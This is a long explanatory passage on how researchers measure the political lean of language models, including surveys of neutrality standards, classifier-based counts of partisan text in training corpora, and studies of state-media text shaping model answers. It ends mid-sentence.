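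*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test, in which people rated assistants' answers to questions taken from Reddit. Liberals approved of the ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than conservatives did, though Grok's answers were the exception. Tam's balanced assistant, by contrast, is one small model from 2024. So forced choices probably exaggerate the lean of many assistants, but they don't create all of it. Which format to use depends on what the researcher wants to know, since a questionnaire is closer to a voter asking an assistant to pick a side, while an open question is closer to a student asking it to explain the debate.

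### Rewording, reversing and repeating the question

A single run of any test is weak evidence of a model's lean, because wording alone can change the result. Debevc and colleagues therefore tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and option order, and averaged the scores. Changing the language typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. The larger models still scored as left and libertarian on average.

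The smallest Gemma model landed near the centre, but it was more unresponsive to the statements than moderate. Debevc and colleagues counted how many of each model's answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, and the smallest model scored 50 per cent on both the economic and social scales, the same as chance. A single run would have missed this pattern, which appeared when they averaged over runs. The largest Gemma model scored 71 per cent on economics and 70 per cent on social questions.

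Reversing the question guards against a different problem, a tendency to agree or disagree regardless of what is proposed. If a model agrees both that the country should close its borders to immigrants and that it should keep them open, its answers show a habit of agreeing rather than a view on immigration. This habit is well known in human surveys, but models may tend to disagree instead. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found no systematic tendency to agree. When the researchers turned a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question in English, however, answers equivalent to "no" rose by between 31 and 203 per cent, depending on the model. A model that tends to answer "no" would look left-wing on a list of conservative proposals and right-wing on a list of progressive ones. Asking each question in both directions lets the two errors cancel.

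Repeating queries reduces the effect of chance on the measurement. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Individual answers varied from one query to the next, but each model's answers clustered around a stable centre. Of the 21 models examined in detail, 11 varied less than the people of any one country. A model's average is therefore worth measuring, even though any one answer may be far from it.

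In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep their stances under more pressure than a change of wording. They asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly international disputes. They asked each question directly, reversed it, added an opposing argument, added arguments for both sides, and translated it into the languages of the countries concerned. Models kept the same stance across all these versions in 118 of 216 cases, or 55 per cent. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19. Translation had the most effect, and models tended to favour the side whose language the question was in.

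Alali and colleagues call this substantial consistency, though the models were inconsistent 45 per cent of the time. It would be unfair to count that inconsistency as failure, since changing an answer after a counter-argument is not a fault. They also report that the models nearly always took a side, but many of the prompts ended with a list such as "[Russia, Ukraine]", which encourages the model to choose one.

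### The trouble with questioning a base model

To learn whether a model's political lean comes from its corpus, researchers need to measure the lean before post-training. But a base model may not answer questions at all, so a weak or central score can mean either that the model has no lean or that it didn't process the prompt as a question. The cue that Bhatia and colleagues added reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

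*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) proposes a task that suits a base model better. The researcher shows the model a questionnaire that a real person has partly filled in, and the model predicts that person's next yes or no. The researcher repeats this for a representative sample of people and averages the predictions for each question. The format makes "yes" and "no" the likely continuations, so it separates a model's ability to follow instructions from its bias. However, the task measures something slightly different from the model's own political lean, because a model that predicts too much support for a policy may be wrong about the public without tending to favour that policy when it answers as an assistant.

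Tam's sentences show why a base model may not have a single lean. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the model wrote in the voice of that conservative think tank, and it wrote just as readily in that of the American Civil Liberties Union. Its average stance therefore depends on which openings the researcher chooses. A comparison between a base model and its assistant should at least use the same prompts for both, as Tam did. Even then, some of the difference will arise because the assistant has learned to answer prompts rather than continue them.

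### What would count as neutral

Measuring political lean requires a reference point, and researchers disagree about which to use. The centre of the Political Compass is a poor choice. Debevc and colleagues note that the test has changed little since 2001 and that its centre need not match average opinion in any country today. Average opinion is also a flawed reference point, because a majority view is not neutral between the majority and everyone else.

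Fisher (2025) argues in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that full neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers should look for workable approximations. These can apply to a single answer, all of one system's answers, or the whole range of systems people use. In the last case, a country with a conservative assistant and a progressive one might be well served even though neither is neutral.

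*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard for single answers called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, an answer to a controversial question is neutral if equal shares of each side would call it fair to their view, and those shares are as large as possible. Stray compares the standard to Wikipedia's rule that articles keep a neutral point of view.

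The later study by Stray and colleagues puts this formally. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval that an answer gets from each side, from 0 to 1. The rule discards any answer if another one would please one side more without pleasing the other less. It then selects the remaining answer with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

Suppose the question about closing the gates has three possible answers. The first scores 0.80 among people who want the gates closed and 0.40 among people who don't. The second scores 0.66 and 0.64, and the third, a bland answer, scores 0.50 in both groups. The bland answer has no gap, but the rule eliminates it because both groups prefer the second. The rule therefore penalises a refusal that both groups dislike equally. Of the two remaining answers, the second wins because its gap is 0.02, against 0.40 for the first.

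Stray and colleagues tested the idea with 7,434 Americans, across 20 issues. They took 200 questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to heavily loaded, and collected eight answers to each. Five were ordinary answers from current models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: one arguing for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each. Participants rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

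| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced answer came closest to the standard on 60 per cent of the issues, and no other type did so on more than 15 per cent. Readers liked it nearly as much as an answer that agreed with them, except on abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent. The lean of the ordinary answers also varied by issue, and on school vouchers and hate speech most of them pleased conservatives more.

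The results are good evidence that the standard is usable, but weaker evidence that it is right. Approval depends on what readers already believe, so an accurate statement that one side dislikes counts against an answer. Stray and colleagues hypothesize that having to satisfy opponents will keep answers factual. Somebody also has to choose the survey question that defines the sides, and some people may not fit either one. For example, a person who wants more refugees and fewer migrant workers belongs to neither side of a dispute about closing the country to immigrants.

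Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, define bias as treating matching cases differently, so a strong opinion does not count as bias. They ask a model to criticise both Christianity and Islam, or to argue about both gun control and gun rights, and check whether it helps equally and uses the same tone. GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam. It scored 38 per cent for even tone, and the best of the other companies' models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47. Because the test does not measure opinions, a model could pass it while openly favouring immigration, or fail it without stating an opinion on anything. Anyone who calls a model biased therefore needs to say which standard it fails.

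### Whether a left lean is a bias or a by-product of accuracy

Some of a model's apparent lean could come from getting facts right. An accurate model will look left-wing on questions where conservatives more often hold a false belief, and right-wing on questions where the left more often does. The Political Compass mixes facts with values. For example, one of its statements endorses astrology, and rejecting that statement affects a model's political score.

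Stray makes the argument with an experiment from early 2024, in which conversations with several models made people of all political leanings more likely, by up to two percentage points, to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Stray does not treat the shift as proof of bias, because measuring it cannot show how the models changed people's minds. If the models left out important information, they manipulated people. If they persuaded people with better facts and arguments, they did nothing wrong, and a model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments.

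A partial test of whether accuracy explains a model's lean is to ask only questions that facts cannot decide. Stray and colleagues chose their 20 issues this way, asking, for example, whether people favour carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. Four of the five models still pleased liberals more than conservatives. Accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lean, but it may explain part of it, because answers to questions of value contain factual claims. A model might favour looser immigration rules because of what it has learned about the effect of immigration on wages, and what it has learned may be right or wrong. None of these studies measures how much of a model's lean is due to accuracy and how much to slant.

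The same difficulty affects the corpus. The right-leaning documents in the midtraining text of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 included pages from the Institute for Creation Research. An engineer who removed those pages for bad science would make the corpus more accurate and also move it to the left.

### Counting left and right in a corpus

That detail comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough attempt so far to measure the politics of training text. A 2026 revision covers newer models, and the figures below come from it unless otherwise stated. It examines six datasets. Four belong to the Allen Institute's OLMo 3: Dolma 3 for pretraining, Dolmino 3 for midtraining, and the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and for preference optimisation. The other two are RefinedWeb, used for Falcon 2, and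 the Pile, used for Pythia.

Corpora of this size are too large to classify in full, so Ceron and colleagues drew random samples by reservoir sampling. To get 200,000 documents, a program keeps the first 200,000 it reads. It then accepts each later document with a probability of 200,000 divided by the number read so far, and each accepted document replaces a randomly chosen one in the sample. This gives every document in the corpus the same chance of being in the final sample. In the earlier version, a sample of 100,000 documents from OLMo 2's pretraining corpus was 4.1 per cent left-leaning and 1.5 per cent right-leaning. A sample of 200,000 gave 4.3 and 1.6 per cent, so sampling error is not a serious worry.

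Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. Their instructions define left as a clear bias towards "Democratic/progressive viewpoints" and right as the Republican and conservative equivalent. A document counts as political if either model labels it left or right, and if the two models choose opposite sides, Gemma's label is used. The neutral group includes both centrist writing and everything unrelated to politics. Ceron and colleagues found that it consisted mostly of material like casual conversation, programming and arithmetic.

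On average, about 5.4 per cent of the pretraining and midtraining documents were political, compared with 2.5 per cent of the post-training documents. All six datasets had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was between 1.66 and 2.55 in the four pretraining and midtraining corpora, 4.47 in the preference data and 6.29 in the SFT data.

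### How far to trust the ratio

In the sample from Dolma 3, the classifier labelled 18,196 documents left and 10,260 right, a ratio of 1.77. Its errors could change that ratio, but each count can be corrected for them. For the left label, precision is the share of documents labelled left that really are left, so multiplying the count by precision removes the false positives. Recall is the share of truly left documents that the classifier finds, so dividing by recall adds back the documents it missed.

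Ceron and colleagues tested the models on 2,923 American news articles that experts had rated for slant. For left-leaning articles, Qwen alone had a precision of 0.862 and a recall of 0.506, so it missed nearly half of them. For right-leaning articles it had 0.813 and 0.727. The correction gives:

- Left: 18,196 × 0.862 / 0.506 ≈ 31,000
- Right: 10,260 × 0.813 / 0.727 ≈ 11,500

The ratio rises from 1.77 to 2.7, or to 2.4 with Gemma's error rates. The two models together label more documents than Gemma does alone, so their joint correction would be smaller than Gemma's on each side. Still, both models miss mainly left-leaning articles, which suggests that 1.77 is too low.

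That conclusion is doubtful because it assumes that precision is the same on the corpus as on the test articles. About 61 per cent of the test articles were political, but only about 5 per cent of the corpus was. When almost everything is neutral, even a low rate of false alarms produces a large share of the political labels. Qwen labelled about 10 per cent of the neutral news articles as political. If it mislabelled neutral web pages at the same rate, the false alarms alone would exceed the 5.4 per cent of pages that got a political label for any reason. Its false-alarm rate on web pages must therefore be lower, presumably because a recipe is easier to recognise as neutral than a report from Congress.

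How much lower matters, because false alarms can shrink the measured skew or create one. Suppose the classifier labels 3,500 of 100,000 web documents left and 2,000 right, a ratio of 1.75. If 1,000 labels on each side are false alarms, 2,500 left and 1,000 right labels are correct, and the true ratio is 2.5. If 2,000 of the left labels and 500 of the right ones are false alarms, 1,500 remain on each side and there is no skew. Ceron and colleagues also tested the classifier on web documents, but that test set contains no neutral documents, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth. Somebody would have to check a random sample of the labelled web pages by hand.

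A second method counts news sources instead of judging individual documents. Ceron and colleagues labelled 94 popular American news outlets by the slant of their articles, then counted how often each outlet appears. Outlets on the left supplied 1.09 per cent of Dolma 3 and those on the right 0.20 per cent. The leftward skew is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain because 74 of the 94 outlets were on the left to begin with. The earlier version of the study also found that right-leaning text comes more often from blogs, which a list of big news sites leaves out.

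### From documents to stances

A left-right count does not show what a corpus contains on a specific issue such as immigration, so Ceron and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini decide whether political documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. Support for a larger welfare state, international cooperation, environmental protection or a liberal society counts as left-wing, while support for free markets, spending cuts, law and order, or restrictions on migration counts as right-wing.

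They checked this classifier against 200 hand-labelled documents for each policy. Precision averaged 0.78 and recall 0.84. The classifier did well on migration (0.86 and 0.99) and worst on law and order (0.69 and 0.79). These rates are based on few examples, because most of the hand-labelled documents took no position. No policy had more than 40 supporting documents or 28 opposing ones.

If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the share in favour is S / (S + O), which Ceron and colleagues use to test whether two corpora differ. The same balance can be expressed as (S − O) / (S + O), which runs from −1 for total opposition to +1 for total support. The sample from OLMo 2's pretraining corpus was fairly evenly divided on restricting migration, with 413 documents in favour and 588 against, for a score of −0.17. The example conversations in that model's SFT data leaned more heavily against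 it, with 17 in favour and 87 against, for a score of −0.67.

Ceron and colleagues then measured the models' stances on the same eight policies and compared them with the text using Pearson's correlation, r. It is 1 when two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

| Model | Training data | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
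| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference optimisation | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, finished assistant | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88. Pythia's result is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to its many invalid answers. Pythia is also the only model that slightly favors restrictions on migration, although the documents in the Pile lean slightly against them.

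### What a correlation over eight policies can prove

An average correlation of 0.88 falls far short of proving that models repeat their corpora. Each correlation is based on only eight points, one for each policy, so the intervals are very wide. For Falcon 2, the interval runs from a moderate correlation to a nearly perfect one.

The eight points also carry less information than eight independent ones would. A hypothetical model that gave the left-wing answer on every policy with equal force would score +1 on the four left-wing policies and −1 on the four right-wing ones. Calculated from the published counts, the correlation between those scores and the stances in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus is 0.93, which is as high as most of the results for real models. A high correlation therefore shows that the corpus and the model both lean left, but it is very little evidence about whether the model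 learned its stance on each issue from the corpus.

It also does not link a model to its own corpus in particular. The stances in RefinedWeb correlate with those in Dolma 3 at 0.96. Falcon 2's stances correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.88, so their correlation with those in Dolma 3, which Falcon 2 was not trained on, must be between 0.70 and 0.98. For OLMo 3, the text from every training stage leans the same way, so the final assistant's stances could have come from any of them.

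Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations are not causal. They argue that the match is already in place during pretraining because r rises only from 0.91 to 0.96 after SFT, but the intervals are so wide that these values are hardly distinguishable. The better evidence is that the OLMo 3 base model's stances already point in the same direction as the assistant's. This is consistent with the corpus setting the direction, but it doesn't show that the direction would have persisted under different post-training.

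### Similar corpora and a more skewed SFT set

For understanding who holds power over a model's values, comparing corpora with each other may matter more than comparing them with models. Dolma 3, Dolmino 3, RefinedWeb and the Pile come from three organisations or groups with different recipes, yet their stances correlate at 0.96 on average. Some of that correlation is again due to everything leaning left. But the stances in all four are also on the same side of each of the eight policies, including restrictions on migration.

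This counts against the idea that engineers put their own politics into a pretraining corpus, unless the teams all shared the same politics. It fits the simpler explanation that the teams drew on the same web and had similar aims. Their choices did have some effect. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of the four, differ significantly from the two OLMo corpora in how strongly they lean on free markets and international cooperation. So far, curation seems to have changed the strength of a corpus's lean on some issues but not its direction. Someone who selected data in order to change the political balance might have a larger effect.

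The SFT data is the most skewed, and it is also the smallest set and the one where people have the most control over each example. Its left-to-right ratio is 6.29, more than three times that of Dolma 3, and its stances are significantly stronger than those of the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies, including migration. Some of this may be because the classifier labels an assistant's polite style as left-leaning. The political conversations include groups built around words such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respectful", which seem to teach the model how to handle offensive requests. A conservative might well teach a model to decline a request for a racist joke, and the classifier could still label the reply as left-leaning.

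The OLMo 3 team had more choice over its SFT data than over the web text in Dolma 3. It could have replaced every political conversation in the SFT data without changing Dolma 3, though part of the skew may have come from the GPT-4.1 answers it used.

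## How to test whether training text causes the lean

To find out whether a corpus causes a model's lean, researchers have to change it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's answers change.

### The ideal experiment and its substitute

Ideally, a developer would train two models on corpora that differ only in whether most newspaper columns about immigration oppose it or support it. The models must have the same design, start from the same random numbers, be trained on documents in the same order and go through the same post-training. The replacement columns should also be about as long and as well written as the ones they replace. If the developer only deleted the columns opposing immigration, the second corpus would contain less about immigration, and any change in the model might come from being trained on less text about the subject.

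The test needs several models per corpus, because training is partly random and two models trained on the same text can answer differently. Suppose three models trained on the first corpus score −0.25, −0.20 and −0.15 on a scale from −1 (opposed to immigration) to +1 (in favour), and three trained on the second corpus score 0, 0.05 and 0.10. The averages differ by 0.25, while scores within each group differ by at most 0.10, so the text is the likely cause. But answering this one question about one topic takes six complete pretraining runs, each on trillions of tokens. Even well-funded outsiders can't copy the training of a commercial model, because the companies don't publish the details.

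Researchers usually take a finished model and continue its pretraining on a small body of selected text. The new text then comes last and unmixed with other text. Models tend to lose some of what they learned earlier as they adjust to later examples (catastrophic forgetting), so text at the end probably has more influence than it would have had in the middle. On the other hand, the amount of added text is tiny. This method can show that a certain kind of text moves a model in a certain direction, but the size of the shift is a poor guide to the text's effect when it makes up one page in sixty of an ordinary corpus.

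### Partisan news and Reddit posts

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues ran what seems to be the first such test of political lean. They assembled left, centre and right corpora of news articles and of Reddit posts, six in all and similar in size. The Reddit centre corpus came from forums that aren't about politics. They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, because they wanted to test the effect of respectable text. They then continued pretraining two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus.

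RoBERTa and GPT-2 can't fill in a questionnaire, so the researchers had to infer their answers to the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa predicts missing words, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probability of words like "agree" with that of words like "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a short reply to each statement, and another model judged whether the reply agreed.

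Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, RoBERTa went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were small. RoBERTa's average change on the social scale was 1.60 points for Reddit and 0.64 for news. Movements in opposite directions presumably cancel in the Reddit average, since a six-point shift on one of the three corpora would otherwise bring it to at least two. Even when Feng and colleagues used more partisan text and more passes over it, RoBERTa did not approach either end of the scale.

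They also found a difference without asking the models for opinions. They trained several versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. The version previously trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people. The version previously trained on right-leaning posts scored 88.0 and 86.9. The versions differ by only one or two points, but this test avoids the weaknesses of the Political Compass.

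The experiment has two larger weaknesses. Left and right Reddit forums differ in subject matter, tone and membership as well as opinion, so the opinions may not be the whole cause. Also, both models are very small by current standards, and neither was trained as an assistant. A modern model has already been trained on far more text, so the same amount of new text might shift it less.

### State media in the training text

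In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six linked studies to test whether governments that control their press also influence the models trained on the resulting text. They concede that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state influence best fits all six together.

In the first study, Waight and colleagues compared Chinese state-coordinated media with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl. China's Publicity Department, an arm of the Communist Party, sends newspapers scripts to print. The state-coordinated media consisted of about 531,000 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts, and about 199,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. The researchers listed every run of five consecutive words in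 each document, then calculated the cosine similarity between two documents' lists, which is 0 when the documents share no such run and 1 when they contain the same runs in the same proportions. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants read pairs that scored just above 0.2, and one saw signs of copying in 86 per cent and the other in 95 per cent.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the corpus. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share was between 3.3 and 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Among those that mention football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. The same comparison with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles matched only 0.13 per cent of the corpus.

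Most matches share passages with a state-coordinated article, often a stock official phrase, rather than reprinting it. Only 12 per cent came from a known government or news website. The ten domains with the most matches include a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues think the most common route is the spread of standard official language across the Chinese internet. A matching page could also quote an official phrase to criticise it, which the method would not detect, though censorship makes that less likely on sites inside China.

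Counting by publisher gives a very different figure. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb corpora for state media websites and found that they supplied 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the corpora and the lists of sites differ, but a count of websites will miss state media text that other sites have copied.

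Even the count by publisher is high in smaller languages. Li and colleagues count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as "state media", so they also report how much comes from outlets whose editorial line a government controls.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
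| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025, mainly because independent state media shrank. State media of every kind fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of all English pages over the same period. By multiplication, controlled outlets went from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of English pages, while independent ones fell from 0.22 to 0.01. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers that began refusing crawlers. They also applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count the parent agency of Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

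### Phrases that commercial models can complete

CulturaX is open, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their corpora. In the second study, Waight and colleagues tested for state-coordinated text indirectly, by checking whether the companies' models could reproduce it. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the original, allowing for small differences. Five models from the GPT and Claude families completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

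Official Chinese is repetitive, so the models might simply have guessed well. To check, the team measured how predictable each opening was, using its entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of cases in which continuation x follows the opening in a sample of CulturaX. Entropy is zero if only one continuation occurs, and grows with the number of possible continuations. It was zero for 44 per cent of the ordinary phrases and 6 per cent of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes memory the better explanation. Many of the ordinary phrases seem to have been website boilerplate, such as notices that a reprinted article does not represent the site's views.

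*Memorization Evidence*, on the project's website, repeats the test and reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Recitation proves only that the phrase was somewhere in the model's training data, perhaps on a page that had copied it. It doesn't show how much such text the corpus held or whether that text affected the model's opinions.

### Training a model on scripted news

The third study is the only one of the six that changes the text. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese and so probably almost no Chinese state media. They made three versions:

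- One learned from newspaper articles that followed government scripts.
- One learned from other articles in China's controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
- One learned from ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, after the team had removed any that resembled state-coordinated media.

The team trained each version on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens each, or at most about 33 million tokens in total. OLMo 3's pretraining used roughly 180,000 times as many. To save computing power, the team used LoRA, which leaves the model's large tables of numbers unchanged and trains a small correction to each. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the correction is the product of a 5,000 by 32 table and a 32 by 5,000 table, so training adjusts 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

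The team then post-trained every version on the same set of about 6,700 instructions with answers, mostly in English, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training, and picked the one more favourable to China. If the extra text had no effect, each model would win half the time. The model retrained on 6,400 examples of scripted news won almost 80 per cent of the comparisons.

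The other two sets of text also made the model more favourable, so some of the effect comes from training on more Chinese text. The scripted news had the strongest effect and the ordinary web pages the weakest. The difference between the two newspaper sets is the most informative result, because neither the Chinese language nor the general style of the Chinese press can explain it. The comparison is also demanding, because the state influences even the articles it does not script. However, the articles were matched only by broad topics, such as business and finance, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that two matched articles may discuss different things. For example, scripted articles may contain more praise of leaders because they mention leaders more often.

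The original model and the one trained on web pages both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The one trained on unscripted news answered no and described the system as a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. Their answers to other questions differed less. All four answered that China's local elections are fair, though the original model answered only "to a certain extent", and the one trained on web pages wrongly added that China has a multi-party system. A win rate measures how often one answer is more favourable, not by how much, so an 80 per cent win rate could reflect many small differences. When GPT-4o instead judged each answer separately, scripted news again raised favourability the most.

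Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China. Answers about China also became more favourable in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. These languages share written characters, and therefore tokens, with the simplified Chinese of the training text. The effect in English was smaller.

Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. They trained their model on the scripted news last, which probably increased its influence. The starting model's weak Chinese may also have helped, because there was little in that language to overwrite. A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions. However, the effect shrank when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so it may not persist through the far longer post-training of a commercial assistant.

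### The same question in Chinese and in English

Nobody outside the companies can retrain GPT or Claude on different text, but the experiment with Llama gives a prediction to check. If state-coordinated text influences commercial models, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants fluent in Chinese chose the more favourable answer without knowing which prompt each came from. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time for other questions, which is close to chance. When a language model judged the answers to a somewhat different set of questions, the figures were 68.8 per cent for Claude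 Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. Correcting the automatic judgements against a sample of human ones hardly changed the results.

The gap between the languages has several possible causes besides state media. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, without any prompting from the government. The companies may also have done less post-training in Chinese, or a model may infer from the language that the reader is Chinese and adjust its tone. The answers about other countries are evidence against the models simply being more complimentary about everything in Chinese. In the automatic comparisons, the models also often described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese, which fits the content of Chinese state media but could equally fit the views of ordinary Chinese writers.

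Many of the researchers' questions were blunt, such as whether a named leader is a dictator, and real users might ask differently. The fifth study therefore used 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The commercial models again answered more favourably in Chinese. Artificial questions therefore don't explain the language gap, but the study does not rule out any other explanation.

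A hand-checked sample of WildChat contained 98 conversations about Chinese politics. In nearly half of them, users asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a document for work. In about 30 per cent, they asked for information or an opinion. What ChatGPT writes for an essay may then reach readers who have not used it themselves.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the press causes the gap, the gap should be larger where control is tighter. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries, not including China. Each of the 37 is home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language. That restriction matters because a government has less influence over text in a language that many other countries share. The team asked four GPT and Claude models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared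 the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

The models were more favourable in the national language where the press was less free. In the freest countries, they answered similarly in both languages or more harshly in the national one. Part of the pattern may therefore come from critical journalism in free countries rather than favourable text in unfree ones. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between news outlets increases demand for negative news.

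Countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways, including wealth and the amount of text online, and these influences are hard to separate with only 37 countries. The team did rule out some alternatives. The pattern generally disappeared when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models are not just more positive in languages such as Turkmen or Vietnamese. The pattern held with five other measures of media freedom, and mostly held with Spanish or Chinese in place of English. It was much weaker for questions about leaders, especially with Claude, which the team attributes to Claude's tendency to avoid judging political figures.

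The models in these audits are now old, but the results held when the team repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on the project's website with the newest models available at publication. Newer models tended to be even more favourable to China when asked in Chinese.

The six studies provide good evidence that state-coordinated text reaches commercial models, and somewhat weaker evidence that it changes their answers. The causal evidence comes from a small open model. Commercial models' answers differ between languages, but that difference has several possible causes. A company could resolve most of this uncertainty by training two versions of a model, one with the documents that match state-coordinated text and one without, and asking both the same questions.

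### Influence without ownership

If Waight and colleagues are right, China's Publicity Department has some influence over American models that it neither owns nor regulates. They believe this influence has so far been unintentional. The department had full discretion over its scripts, but it wrote them for Chinese readers, without language models in mind. Newspapers printed the scripts, other websites repeated the phrases, and Common Crawl collected the pages. A developer in California then used the archive because it was large and free. The developer could have excluded the text but probably never considered it.

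Influence through the press is weaker than direct control. When the team compared R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with GPT-4o, R1 gave the answer more favourable to China on 99 per cent of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. A government that regulates a developer can affect what its model says in every language, while influence through the press seems to work best in the language the press publishes in.

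Waight and colleagues expect any institution, not just a government with censors, to have this kind of influence if it produces a large amount of text on a subject, words it consistently, and publishes it in a language that few other countries use and that is scarce in training data. They tested the idea with childhood vaccination schedules from 59 countries, asking models in each national language at what age a child should receive a given dose. The models most often gave the American schedule. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models were more likely to give the local answer if the language was used mainly in that country. Here the institution was a health ministry, and most parents would want the model to follow its schedule.

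When independent publishers block crawlers or charge readers, state-controlled outlets, which rarely charge, make up a larger share of the news that crawlers can still collect. Governments also have more reason to publish text to influence models now that researchers have shown it might work.

Removing the influence would be difficult for a developer. Blocking known Chinese government and news sites would have caught only about an eighth of the matching documents in CulturaX. Filtering by the text itself would catch more, but it would remove up to a quarter of the Chinese pages about some political subjects, and the model would know less about how China's government describes itself.

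## How to test whether later training overrides the corpus

In Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2, the scripted news still had an effect after a short round of post-training, but the comparison does not show how much the post-training reduced that effect.

### Two corpora and two kinds of post-training

Measuring how much survives takes one more step than the ideal experiment with two corpora and identical post-training. Researchers have to question both models, A and B, before the post-training as well as after it. The retention ratio is the difference after post-training divided by the difference before it:

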